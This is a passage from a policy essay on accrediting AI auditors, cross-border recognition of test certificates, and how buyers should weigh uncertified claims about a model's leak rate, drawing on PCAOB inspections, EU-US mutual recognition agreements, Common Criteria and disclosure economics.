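Other inspection results don't settle the question. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, slightly more than the year before, so the large American improvement was not part of a global trend. But the PCAOB still found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

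There is better evidence that inspections helped over the longer term. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* compares companies for which PCAOB inspections began at different times. Once inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more. Some foreign governments have kept PCAOB inspectors out. Foreign auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than those that were not, although the two groups had looked similar before inspections began.

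The findings also seem to reflect real differences between firms. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny studied auditors that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Clients were more likely to restate their accounts if their auditor's inspection report identified serious deficiencies.

The PCAOB's new board plans to focus on firms' systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A good system can prevent mistakes in audits that inspectors don't have time to read. But inspectors can't tell whether people follow the system unless they check enough individual audits. Readers of inspection reports may not learn much about these systems, since the law keeps quality-control criticisms secret if the firm fixes them within twelve months, as the PCAOB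 (2026) explains in its KPMG report.

### A warning from security certificates

A recent case in software security suggests that comparing reports could catch problems that occasional visits miss. Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and for certification under ISO 27001, a security management standard. In March 2026 an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver accused the company, in *Delve* (2026), of giving clients fabricated evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also alleged that over 99% of Delve's recent clients had used one of two audit firms.

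Delve denied the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The claims against Delve remain allegations, and the leaked documents alone can't show whether any particular client's security was poor.

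Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* describes 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports as nearly identical, down to the same grammatical mistakes. It also says that none of the 259 reports covering a period of time recorded a security incident. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence than the copied text, because its likelihood depends heavily on how common incidents are. If each company independently had a 5% chance of an incident, the chance that none had one would be about 1 in 600,000, but with a 1% chance each, it would be about 7%.

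If the description is accurate, an overseer who compared a few dozen reports would have found the copying in an afternoon, but one who read a single report from each audit firm might have missed it. An AI accreditor could require auditors to file every report and the underlying test results in a common format, then search the filings for copied findings and suspiciously similar leak rates.

### Building a PCAOB for AI

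Besides an overseer modeled on the PCAOB, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers and specialty endorsements. An auditor could then qualify to test for leaks without claiming expertise in biological weapons. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality, with public results.

Capture would do more damage at the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, because the clearinghouse would decide both who could audit and who got the work. Separate offices could handle the two jobs, with different managers and published records of each assignment.

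Either body would have trouble finding staff. People who can judge a test of a frontier model often work for developers or auditors, or may hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between audit roles and industry. The PCAOB's experience suggests that accreditors need cooling-off periods too, but long ones could rule out many of the few qualified candidates. As a compromise, recent industry employees could give technical advice while people without those ties vote on findings.

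A small market would also make it hard to punish auditors severely. Four firms audit companies that account for about 80% of US stock market value, so closing one would disrupt many companies. If three auditors served six large AI developers, suspending one could leave two developers without a valid audit. California's SB 813 calls for procedures to suspend auditors, but an accreditor in a small market also needs smaller penalties, such as fines, a narrower scope of accreditation or compulsory re-testing at the auditor's expense.

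A harder problem is the lack of settled standards. The PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed rules about evidence, but AI accreditors have no agreed test for a leak rate. They could partly avoid this by planting models whose leak rate they already know. Suppose an accreditor builds a model that leaks in about 5 of every 1,000 attempts of a particular kind, and has a cooperating company submit it for an ordinary audit. An auditor that makes 10,000 such attempts should find around 50 leaks. One that reports three has probably tested badly or lied. With enough planted models, the accreditor could estimate each auditor's false-pass rate. The estimate would cover only weaknesses that the accreditor knows how to plant, though, so an auditor could score well and still miss a new kind of attack.

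Nonprofit status wouldn't protect such a body from politics. The PCAOB is also a nonprofit, yet the SEC replaced most of its board and the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it. Brundage and colleagues favor having the government approve the new body's standards, but this would also give officials a way to weaken those standards. A levy set for several years could protect the budget. Protecting board members from dismissal may be harder after the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision.

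Publishing more inspection data could make political interference easier to detect. The new body could report how many deficiencies its inspectors proposed and how many its board removed, without identifying the developers involved. It could also publish a separate deficiency rate for randomly chosen audits, since a rate based mainly on risky audits can fall just because inspectors picked different ones. A sudden improvement would still need an explanation, but outsiders would have some evidence to judge it by.

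Inspectors could check whether an auditor had enough evidence for what it signed, which is the PCAOB's basic question, even before anyone agrees on the best test. If an auditor had certified the customer-service model for twelve months based on one test in March, an inspector might confirm all four leaks and still mark the audit deficient, because nothing in the file supported a claim about how the model would behave the following February.

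## Does recognition across borders preserve or weaken assurance?

An accreditor in California can inspect auditors there, but the models they test are sold worldwide. Suppose the developer offers its customer-service model to a second telephone company, in France, along with a certificate from a laboratory in a third country. The French company knows nothing about the laboratory, which no French regulator has inspected. If France accepts the certificate, the developer avoids paying for another audit, but French subscribers depend on how well a foreign government supervises its testers.

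### What a country can recognize

Most mutual recognition agreements cover only test results. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that under such an agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules. The importing country keeps its rules and procedures but doesn't repeat the test. If French law set a maximum leak rate, the foreign laboratory would have to test against the French limit, even if its own country had a looser one or none.

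Accepting another country's rules goes much further, and Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. A product that is legal to sell in Auckland is generally also legal to sell in Sydney, even if it doesn't meet Australian standards. The two governments assume they want roughly the same level of safety, and they exempt products for which they don't want to rely on that assumption, such as road vehicles and gas appliances. If two countries had this arrangement for AI and one allowed ten times as many leaks as the other, developers could sell the leakier models in both.

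Accreditors also have agreements with one another, but these don't oblige governments to accept anything. Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran one worldwide arrangement for testing, calibration and inspection, and IAF ran another for certification, validation and verification. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, the two organizations decided in October 2019 to merge, and 156 accreditation bodies were among the first members of their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. According to its launch announcement, existing accreditations remain valid and peer evaluation continues.

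A report on the model's leak rate and a validation of the twelve-month forecast could therefore both be recognized across borders under one arrangement. The merger makes the system easier to use, but it doesn't make the peer evaluations stricter.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

The European Union and the United States tried to recognize each other's test results in six sectors. Under the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition had to offer assurance equivalent to that of each side's own procedures. Advocates estimated that savings could reach $1.5 billion or more. Pelkmans and de Brito (2015) conclude in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the agreement worked for only about a fifth of export flows at the time.

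| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Worked from December 2000 | Makers increasingly used international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Worked from December 2000 | Both sides designated dozens of laboratories |
| Recreational boats | Worked from June 2000 until 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the agreement didn't cover |
| Electrical safety | Never worked | The American regulator rejected laboratories that EU countries had designated |
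| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides regulated devices differently and never finished building confidence |
| Drug-plant inspections | Stalled until 2017 | The FDA wanted to assess each EU country separately |

Mutual recognition for electrical safety failed partly because the EU and the US started from different systems. In the EU, manufacturers could declare their own low-voltage appliances safe, so American exporters already had easy access. European exporters needed approval from laboratories accepted by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. Under the agreement, OSHA was to rely on European authorities for site visits, but it insisted on making its own and began charging for them. It also received applications from 15 countries, many not in English, and rejected a number as incomplete. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee could have solved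 problems like these.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was even more cautious about drug factories. The agreement would have let it rely on European inspections of manufacturing practice, but it first wanted to study each country's laws and inspectors and hold joint training and inspections. An official said the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health" for the sake of trade. The FDA also complained that it had not been given enough money for the extra work.

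A separate 2004 agreement on marine equipment was much easier to reach. Both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules, so they could accept each other's approvals for 49 types of equipment without first settling whose requirements to use. That year, the European Commission decided that negotiating new agreements without such shared rules was not worth the effort.

The drug agreement eventually recovered, and the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect plants to the same standard as European authorities. That November the FDA accepted the inspectors of seven current EU members, including France and Italy. It accepted Germany's in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, in July 2019. European importers could then stop retesting batches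 of American medicines for human use if the manufacturer had already done the required tests in the United States.

The FDA took until May 29, 2026 to finish assessing the authorities responsible for veterinary medicines. The working agreement still excludes human vaccines, and each side keeps the right to inspect a plant in the other's territory at any time.

The agreement's revival is good evidence that recognition can work without requiring a regulator to trust everyone at once. Every EU country eventually passed, but the assessments may still have been useful, since a country expecting the FDA's assessors had a reason to fix its weaknesses before they came. But the last EU country's human-drug inspectors didn't qualify until two decades after the signing, which is a very long time compared with the life of an AI model.

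### How much trade is at stake

The case for recognition is partly economic, and the evidence for the economic benefit is positive but limited. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe a survey of research up to 2009. Six of the nine qualitative studies it covered found that mutual recognition agreements clearly increased trade, while three found little or no effect. Two of three econometric studies also found an increase. The third examined an agreement between Australia and the EU only two or three years after it took effect, which may have been too early to detect an increase.

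In a later econometric study, Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) found that commitments on technical barriers in trade agreements increased trade by about 7%. The figure covers several kinds of commitment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing certificates. They also found that adopting common standards or regulations tended to help trade more than mutual recognition did.

One reason may be that repeated testing is a small part of the cost of selling abroad. A 2013 estimate put the cost of non-tariff barriers at 21.5% of the value of American goods exported to the EU, and 25.4% for EU goods exported to America. Correia de Brito and colleagues think duplicate testing and certification probably accounts for no more than a few percentage points of that. Meeting two different sets of rules costs much more. Barriers still cost about 20% in telecoms and related equipment, even though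 the recognition agreement was working.

An audit can cost an AI developer hundreds of thousands of dollars, while changing a filter for one country may be cheap. If ten countries each required their own $300,000 audit, a developer would pay $3 million to enter all ten, which might keep a small developer out of most of those markets.

The French telephone company cannot learn from any of these studies whether recognized products were as safe as the others, because trade grows both when countries stop repeating good tests and when they start accepting bad ones.

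### When recognition ends overnight

Recognition can also end even if neither the product nor its certifier changes. Until May 26, 2021, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices. That day a new EU regulation took effect, and the two sides had not updated their agreement to cover it. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) announced that the EU would no longer accept existing certificates from Swiss bodies under the agreement. New Swiss devices of medium or high risk needed certification inside the EU.

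The Commission had refused to fully update the mutual recognition agreement unless Switzerland accepted a broader agreement on how Swiss law should follow EU law and how to settle disputes. It didn't accuse the Swiss certifiers of poor work. The EU had offered a transition period of up to three years, but the two sides failed to agree on it in time. Switzerland continued to accept certificates that EU bodies had already issued under the mutual recognition agreement.

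The EU and Switzerland signed a new package on March 2, 2026, that updates their agreement across twenty product sectors (MedTech Europe, *EU–Switzerland relations*, 2026). The Swiss upper house backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026), and the European Parliament approved it in late November with 584 votes in favor (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026). Even if the package takes effect in 2027, medical devices will have gone about six years without full recognition. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) expects regular updates under the new terms to keep the agreement in line with EU law.

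In this case, as with recreational boats, recognition ended because one side changed its rules and the agreement wasn't updated to match. AI rules will probably change more often than boat rules. If the French company's certificate came from a laboratory in Zurich, the certificate could lose its legal status even if the model leaked no more than before. The company should therefore keep the laboratory's full test report, which would still be useful evidence about the model.

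### The weakest-link argument

A more serious worry is that when a certificate from any member country counts in all of them, a developer whose model might fail can apply wherever the testers are most lenient. Laboratories elsewhere then lose business and may become more lenient themselves. Subscribers in even the strictest country end up with only the protection that the most lenient country provides.

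Suppose ten countries each have one laboratory that tests AI models, and all ten recognize one another's laboratories. Nine of the laboratories wrongly pass 5% of failing models, and the tenth passes half. If developers chose a laboratory at random, 9.5% of failing models would get a certificate. If every developer with a failing model went to the tenth laboratory, 50% would. An accreditor who looked only at the laboratories' average error rate would greatly underestimate how many failing models could be certified.

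Recognition can weaken assurance even if no member is lenient. A developer can already take a failing model to one laboratory after another until it passes by luck, and recognition would make that one pass valid in all ten countries. The laboratories would need a shared register of failed tests to prevent this.

Europe's medical-device certifiers are probably the best real example of how automatic recognition lets weak certifiers reach a large market. A certificate from any notified body opened the whole EU market, although only one country's officials had approved that body. Joint audits in 2013 exposed weak certifiers among these bodies. This doesn't show how many manufacturers chose them because they were weak.

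### Security certificates and the ceiling of 2014

IT security has been trying to control this problem for longer. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) then accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that 17 national schemes can issue certificates, which usually last five years.

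Each certificate can include an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which describes how deep and rigorous the evaluation was. The original arrangement, from 2000, recognized certificates up to EAL4. Its replacement, from September 2014, generally recognizes them only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's IT security agency.

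The main exception to the EAL2 limit is for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of security requirements for one type of product. Governments, vendors and laboratories write these profiles together. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, agreed in 2012, says the profiles should help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results." Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit for all other products.

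The ceiling makes sense if deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgment. Two laboratories that follow the same detailed profile should do similar work, but without a shared profile, two certificates marked EAL4 may represent quite different amounts of scrutiny. Members promise to accept only the part of the work they expect to be comparable, so they don't have to settle which laboratory was better.

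The ceiling also leaves out much of what vendors pay for. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that half of active certificates were at EAL4 or above. Unless these products also meet a shared profile, other CCRA members only have to recognize their evaluations up to EAL2. Some European countries recognized higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement, which suggests a smaller group with closer ties can agree on a higher ceiling.

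It is harder to say how often vendors look for lenient laboratories. They choose and pay their evaluators, so they have the same incentive as an AI developer to look for leniency, but that doesn't show how many act on it. Anderson and Fuloria warn in *Certification and Evaluation* that certification can easily become "security theatre," and *SoK* (2026), a review of how these evaluations fail, traces their concern to misaligned incentives.

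France, Germany and the Netherlands have issued the most certificates, and they are not obviously the easiest places to get one, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument that recognition across borders causes a race to the bottom. For products built on other certified components, the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust*. Vendors may prefer these countries because the laboratories know their products well, or because buyers trust the issuer. An issuer's reputation can therefore counter a race to the bottom, at least when buyers know enough to care. A vendor could still choose the most lenient laboratory within a respected scheme, and the national totals wouldn't show it.

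Even when the laboratory is strict, a country that recognizes a foreign certificate can inherit a mismatch between the configuration that was certified and the one customers run. *SoK* notes that people have complained about this mismatch for forty years, under three different systems.

### Safeguards that stop a weak member

The FDA's method deals with the weakest link most directly, because the agency assessed each country before relying on its inspectors. It would have excluded a lenient country and gone ahead with the others. But assessments take skilled staff, and the number needed grows quickly as more countries take part. If twenty countries each assessed the other nineteen, they would need 380.

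In peer evaluation, a team drawn from several member countries assesses each country once, and the others rely on its report, so twenty countries need only twenty assessments. But team members may hesitate to fail a country whose officials will later assess their own, or whose government buys their country's exports. The report also needs to include results from real tests, because an accreditor can satisfy ISO/IEC 17011 while a laboratory it accredited uses attacks that no longer work on any model.

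A ceiling on recognition limits the damage if peer evaluation misses a problem. It works best when members tie it to a particular kind of test, as the CCRA does with its shared profiles. Safeguard clauses limit the damage after recognition has begun. For example, the 1998 agreement let either side suspend recognition of a laboratory, and the current drug agreement preserves the right to inspect.

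Such clauses are useful only if somebody notices that a certificate is wrong. A French regulator could check a certificate cheaply, without traveling, by rerunning a sample of the foreign laboratory's saved attacks on a sealed copy of the model. If every member had a right to do this, a lenient laboratory could expect checks from regulators that its own government doesn't control. An agreement would have to guarantee access to the sealed copy, and developers might resist giving several governments that access.

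Faveri, Shank and colleagues argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) that intentional overlap between countries' AI rules would discourage international companies from shopping for the most convenient regulator. Common rules reduce the reasons to shop around but don't remove them, because two countries with identical rules can have very different inspectors.

### What AI law allows so far

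Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a foreign certifier can do the work of a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country. The certifier must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. It would assess systems against EU law, so lax AI rules in its own country wouldn't lower the standard, but its testing could still be lax.

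An agreement between the EU and the United States would probably face the same imbalance that arose over electrical safety. The EU lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, while some bills in Congress would require large developers to use licensed auditors or get approval before release. European developers might then face stricter checks in America than American developers face in Europe. The two sides would also regulate different things, since the American bills mostly concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the EU's certification rules concern uses such as biometric identification.

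California's SB 813 allows some reuse of work done elsewhere. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency is to avoid duplicate obligations where practicable, including by accepting audits and reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements," as long as they also satisfy California's own. This is much closer to recognizing test results than to recognizing another jurisdiction's rules.

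The provision doesn't specify who decides whether two sets of requirements are similar enough, or mention the country where the auditor works. It applies to the part of the law on designating auditors, so it may mainly help an auditor who has already documented its methods for another regulator, and do little for a developer who wants one audit to count everywhere. The agency has until 2028 to settle such questions. It could require the original test data along with any outside report, so that its staff could check a sample.

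National AI institutes have started checking whether they get the same results, which could matter more than either law. In November 2024, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They reported that even minor differences in method could affect the results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents in several languages, including for leaks of sensitive information, which is much closer to the telephone company's problem.

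These exercises are research, and no country has agreed to accept another's certificates because of them. But they resemble the joint inspections that the FDA wanted before it would rely on European inspectors. They also show why an accurate certificate may not be enough abroad. If the foreign laboratory attacked the model only in English, the leak rate it measured is weak evidence of how often the model leaks when someone impersonates an account holder in French.

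The institutes could go further by sending every laboratory the same model with a planted weakness and publishing each laboratory's result. Countries could then recognize results from tests on which their laboratories agree, such as counts of leaks from a fixed set of scripted attacks, and keep repeating the other tests. But the tests that laboratories agree on most easily may be the least informative. A fixed set of attacks gives similar results in Paris and Singapore but misses new tricks. Skilled human attackers find more, though two teams may find different things. A sensible limit would be to accept the scripted result automatically and leave the French company, or its regulator, to arrange a smaller test by human attackers in French.

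## How far should an uncertified claim be discounted?

Unlike the French company, many buyers will have no certificate to examine, only the developer's word that its model leaks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 manipulation attempts and will stay that safe for twelve months. They have to decide how far to discount that claim because no certifier has confirmed it. A certificate may be missing because the model failed a test or because the developer couldn't afford testing, so the right discount depends on how common each case is.

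### Why buyers might assume the worst

Akerlof's lemons argument explains why honest developers would want a certificate. Suppose telephone companies would pay $100,000 a year for a model that meets the claim and $40,000 for one that doesn't, and that 60% of the developers who make the claim do so truthfully. Buyers who can't tell the two kinds of model apart will offer the average, $76,000. If it costs $80,000 a year to keep a model safe enough to meet the claim, honest developers lose money on every sale. They leave the market or stop meeting the claim, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $40,000.

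A reliable certificate would let honest developers charge the full price, but it would also change what buyers think of developers without one. Grossman (1981) explains this with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside before the sale. The seller may say little but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterward. If the seller promises "at least six," the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. Sellers therefore do best to state the exact number, even when it is low or they have no competitors.

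Suppose five developers have models that leak 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times per 1,000 attempts. If none has a certificate, buyers assume the average rate of 3, so the two best developers get certified to show that they do better. The average among the other three is now 4, so the developer with a rate of 3 has a reason to get certified too. The developer with a rate of 4 follows, and buyers can then work out that the last one has a rate of 5. Economists call this process unraveling.

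In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism," assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavorable. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the best ones, so the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the developer publishes three of its ten test results, with leak rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 per 1,000, the telephone company should assume the other seven were 0.7 or higher.

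### Why honest developers might stay silent

Grossman's argument requires that sellers can prove their quality at almost no cost. An audit of a frontier developer costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a developer with a safe model may skip it to save money. A suitable certificate also has to exist, and buyers have to know about it. California may not designate any IVOs before 2028, so the lack of a report from one is no reason to doubt a developer in 2026. Milgrom assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding something. A telephone company that has never heard of leak testing won't notice that a developer has no results to show.

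Sellers also have to know how good their own product is. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) found in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a profit-maximizing certifier will design its service so that some sellers never learn their product's quality. Buyers then can't distinguish a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no result. Some developers probably have no result, because measuring a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of well-designed attacks.

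Some sellers with good products stay silent even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao show that better information can make customers more willing to switch between competing products, which forces prices down. A developer with an excellent model might therefore prefer that buyers cannot easily compare leak rates.

These conditions are much harder to meet for the retention claim than for the resistance claim. A developer who could easily have paid a laboratory to test today's model, and didn't, deserves some suspicion. But nobody can yet test next February's model, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues designed to catch later changes were not yet practical when proposed. The missing certificate therefore adds very little to the telephone company's other good reasons to doubt the twelve-month promise.

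### What certifiers choose to reveal

Unraveling can also leave buyers with certificates that contain little information. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. The certifier can still keep a large share of the value created by trade, because sellers will pay to avoid being taken for the worst. Nearly every developer might then hold a certificate that rules out only terrible models.

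Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Gujarat's pollution auditors are a less hopeful example, since they competed for plants' business and often reported false readings. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out another limit to the monopoly result. If producers can choose the quality of their products, as AI developers can, certifiers have to reveal some information to give producers a reason to improve.

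Even an honest certificate may leave out the most useful number. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) predict that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what to reveal. They also find that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard.

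A pass/fail certificate for "fewer than 1 in 1,000" would look the same for a model that leaks 0.9 times per 1,000 attempts and one that leaks 0.1 times, so the telephone company should ask for the measured rate. If the developer has that number and won't share it, Grossman's reasoning suggests assuming the rate is close to the limit.

### Three markets for the same certificate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the discount. Suppose 1,000 developers make the claim and it is true for 600 of them. Without any certification, a buyer should therefore think that a given claim has a 60% chance of being true. A certifier passes 95% of the true claimants who apply. Let T be the share of true claimants who apply, F the share of false claimants who apply, and f the certifier's false-pass rate. The chance that an uncertified claim is true is then:

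0.6 × (1 − 0.95T) / [0.6 × (1 − 0.95T) + 0.4 × (1 − fF)]

The numerator is the number of true claimants without a certificate, and the denominator is the number of all claimants without one. In market (a), 80% of true claimants and 50% of false claimants apply, and the false-pass rate is 20%. Of the 600 true claimants, 480 apply and 456 pass, which leaves 144 without a certificate. Of the 400 false claimants, 200 apply and 40 pass, which leaves 360 without one. An uncertified claim is therefore true in 144 of 504 cases, or 29%.

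| | (a) Common and fairly strict | (b) Rare and fairly strict | (c) Lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claimants who apply | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| False claimants who apply | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Certified developers (true / false) | 456 / 40 | 114 / 8 | 171 / 256 |
| Uncertified developers (true / false) | 144 / 360 | 486 / 392 | 429 / 144 |
| Chance that a certified claim is true | 92% | 93% | 40% |
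| Chance that an uncertified claim is true | 29% | 55% | 75% |
| Discount from 60% | 31 points | 5 points | None (belief rises 15 points) |

The certifier is equally good in (a) and (b), and a certificate is about equally strong evidence in both. But a missing certificate counts against a developer far more in (a), because most honest developers there have one. In (c), 64% of false claimants get a certificate and only 28.5% of true claimants do, so a buyer should trust uncertified developers more than certified ones.

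Markets for AI certificates that cover leak rates are probably closest to (b) today, or earlier in their development, so a missing certificate should lower a buyer's belief in a claim by only a few percentage points. The claim is still risky to rely on, because it had a 40% chance of being false to begin with.

The 60% starting figure is an assumption, and in (b) it affects the answer more than the discount does. If only 30% of developers' claims were true, an uncertified claim in (b) would have a 26% chance of being true. The discount would be about 4 points, but the buyer would be much more doubtful than with a 60% start. Nobody has good data on the starting figure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 55% of the experts surveyed had little or no trust in companies to handle AI responsibly, but general distrust doesn't show how many specific claims are false.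 A buyer could get better evidence by checking how a developer's earlier claims turned out.

A buyer can also learn from asking why a developer has no certificate. Of the 504 uncertified developers in (a), 184 applied and failed, and 24 of those (13%) were telling the truth. The other 320 never applied, and 120 of them (38%) were telling the truth. The 29% is an average across both groups.

### Do buyers notice what is missing?

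Unraveling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence, and experiments suggest that many aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it or stay silent. Informed players revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players didn't lower their estimates enough in response to silence. The silent players had predicted these reactions accurately on average, so hiding bad news was a sensible strategy.

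Players showed this excess trust when they didn't get repeated feedback, so such feedback seems to matter. A telephone company may choose a model once every few years and never learn about most of the leaks, so it gets very little feedback. Its purchasing staff are professionals, which may make them more skeptical than the players, but experience teaches them little if they can't see the results of their choices.

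Restaurant hygiene grades provide evidence from a real market. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection. Some cities required restaurants to display the card, while others at first let them choose. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score before the cards, but that with them an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

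Restaurants' hygiene scores improved almost as much where displaying a hygiene card was voluntary as where it was mandatory. This fits the theory that customers will be suspicious of a restaurant with no card in the window, so every restaurant has a reason to clean up. But Jin and Leslie acknowledge that restaurants in the voluntary cities may instead have expected display to become mandatory soon, as it did in most of those cities within a year.

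Whether the cards made anyone healthier is less clear. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. Southern California had recently had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so illness was likely to fall there anyway. In a reply that year, Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion but reported that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a response to them, added two earlier years of data and found no evidence of an effect. Customers' reaction to a grade is therefore weak evidence that the grade made the product safer.

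Arizona's Maricopa County made its restaurant inspection grades voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were countersignaling, or staying silent to show that they didn't need the grade.

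A famous AI developer might skip certification for the same reason, but the telephone company shouldn't assume so. Diners can judge much of a restaurant for themselves, while a developer's fame may have little to do with its leak rate.

Making bad results harder to miss changes behavior. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to other restaurants. Adding an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. A regulator could similarly require each AI product listing to include a line for independent tests, so that a developer with no such tests would have to write "none." A VoxEU column on the disclosure experiments recommends that policymakers help customers understand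 what it means when a company discloses nothing.

### A seal that was a bad sign

Market (c) has a real counterpart. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

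| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. So the absence of a TRUSTe seal was no reason to trust a site less.

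TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves. By Edelman's account, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years and hadn't required any member to change after 3,416 complaints. BBBOnLine, a competing program, examined applicants more closely. Its better result rests on only three untrustworthy sites and wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that strictness worked.

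TRUSTe's members also got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, while 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 were. He suggests that some visitors were slow to notice this. The well-known companies that joined first gave the seal a good reputation, and less careful sites could then profit from it for years. An AI certificate could decline in the same way if careful developers join first and the certifier then relaxes its checks to attract more customers.

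In a 2006 response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The 12% figure doesn't give the false-pass rate, because it doesn't show how many applicants should have failed. The second point is stronger, since the changes may have improved the sites. But a visitor choosing between two sites needs to know which is safer, and the changes don't show that.

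Edelman discloses that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests covered problems that TRUSTe's rules didn't address, so some sites may have followed every TRUSTe rule and still failed the tests. That would make TRUSTe less dishonest, but it wouldn't have helped visitors who took the seal as a sign of general safety.

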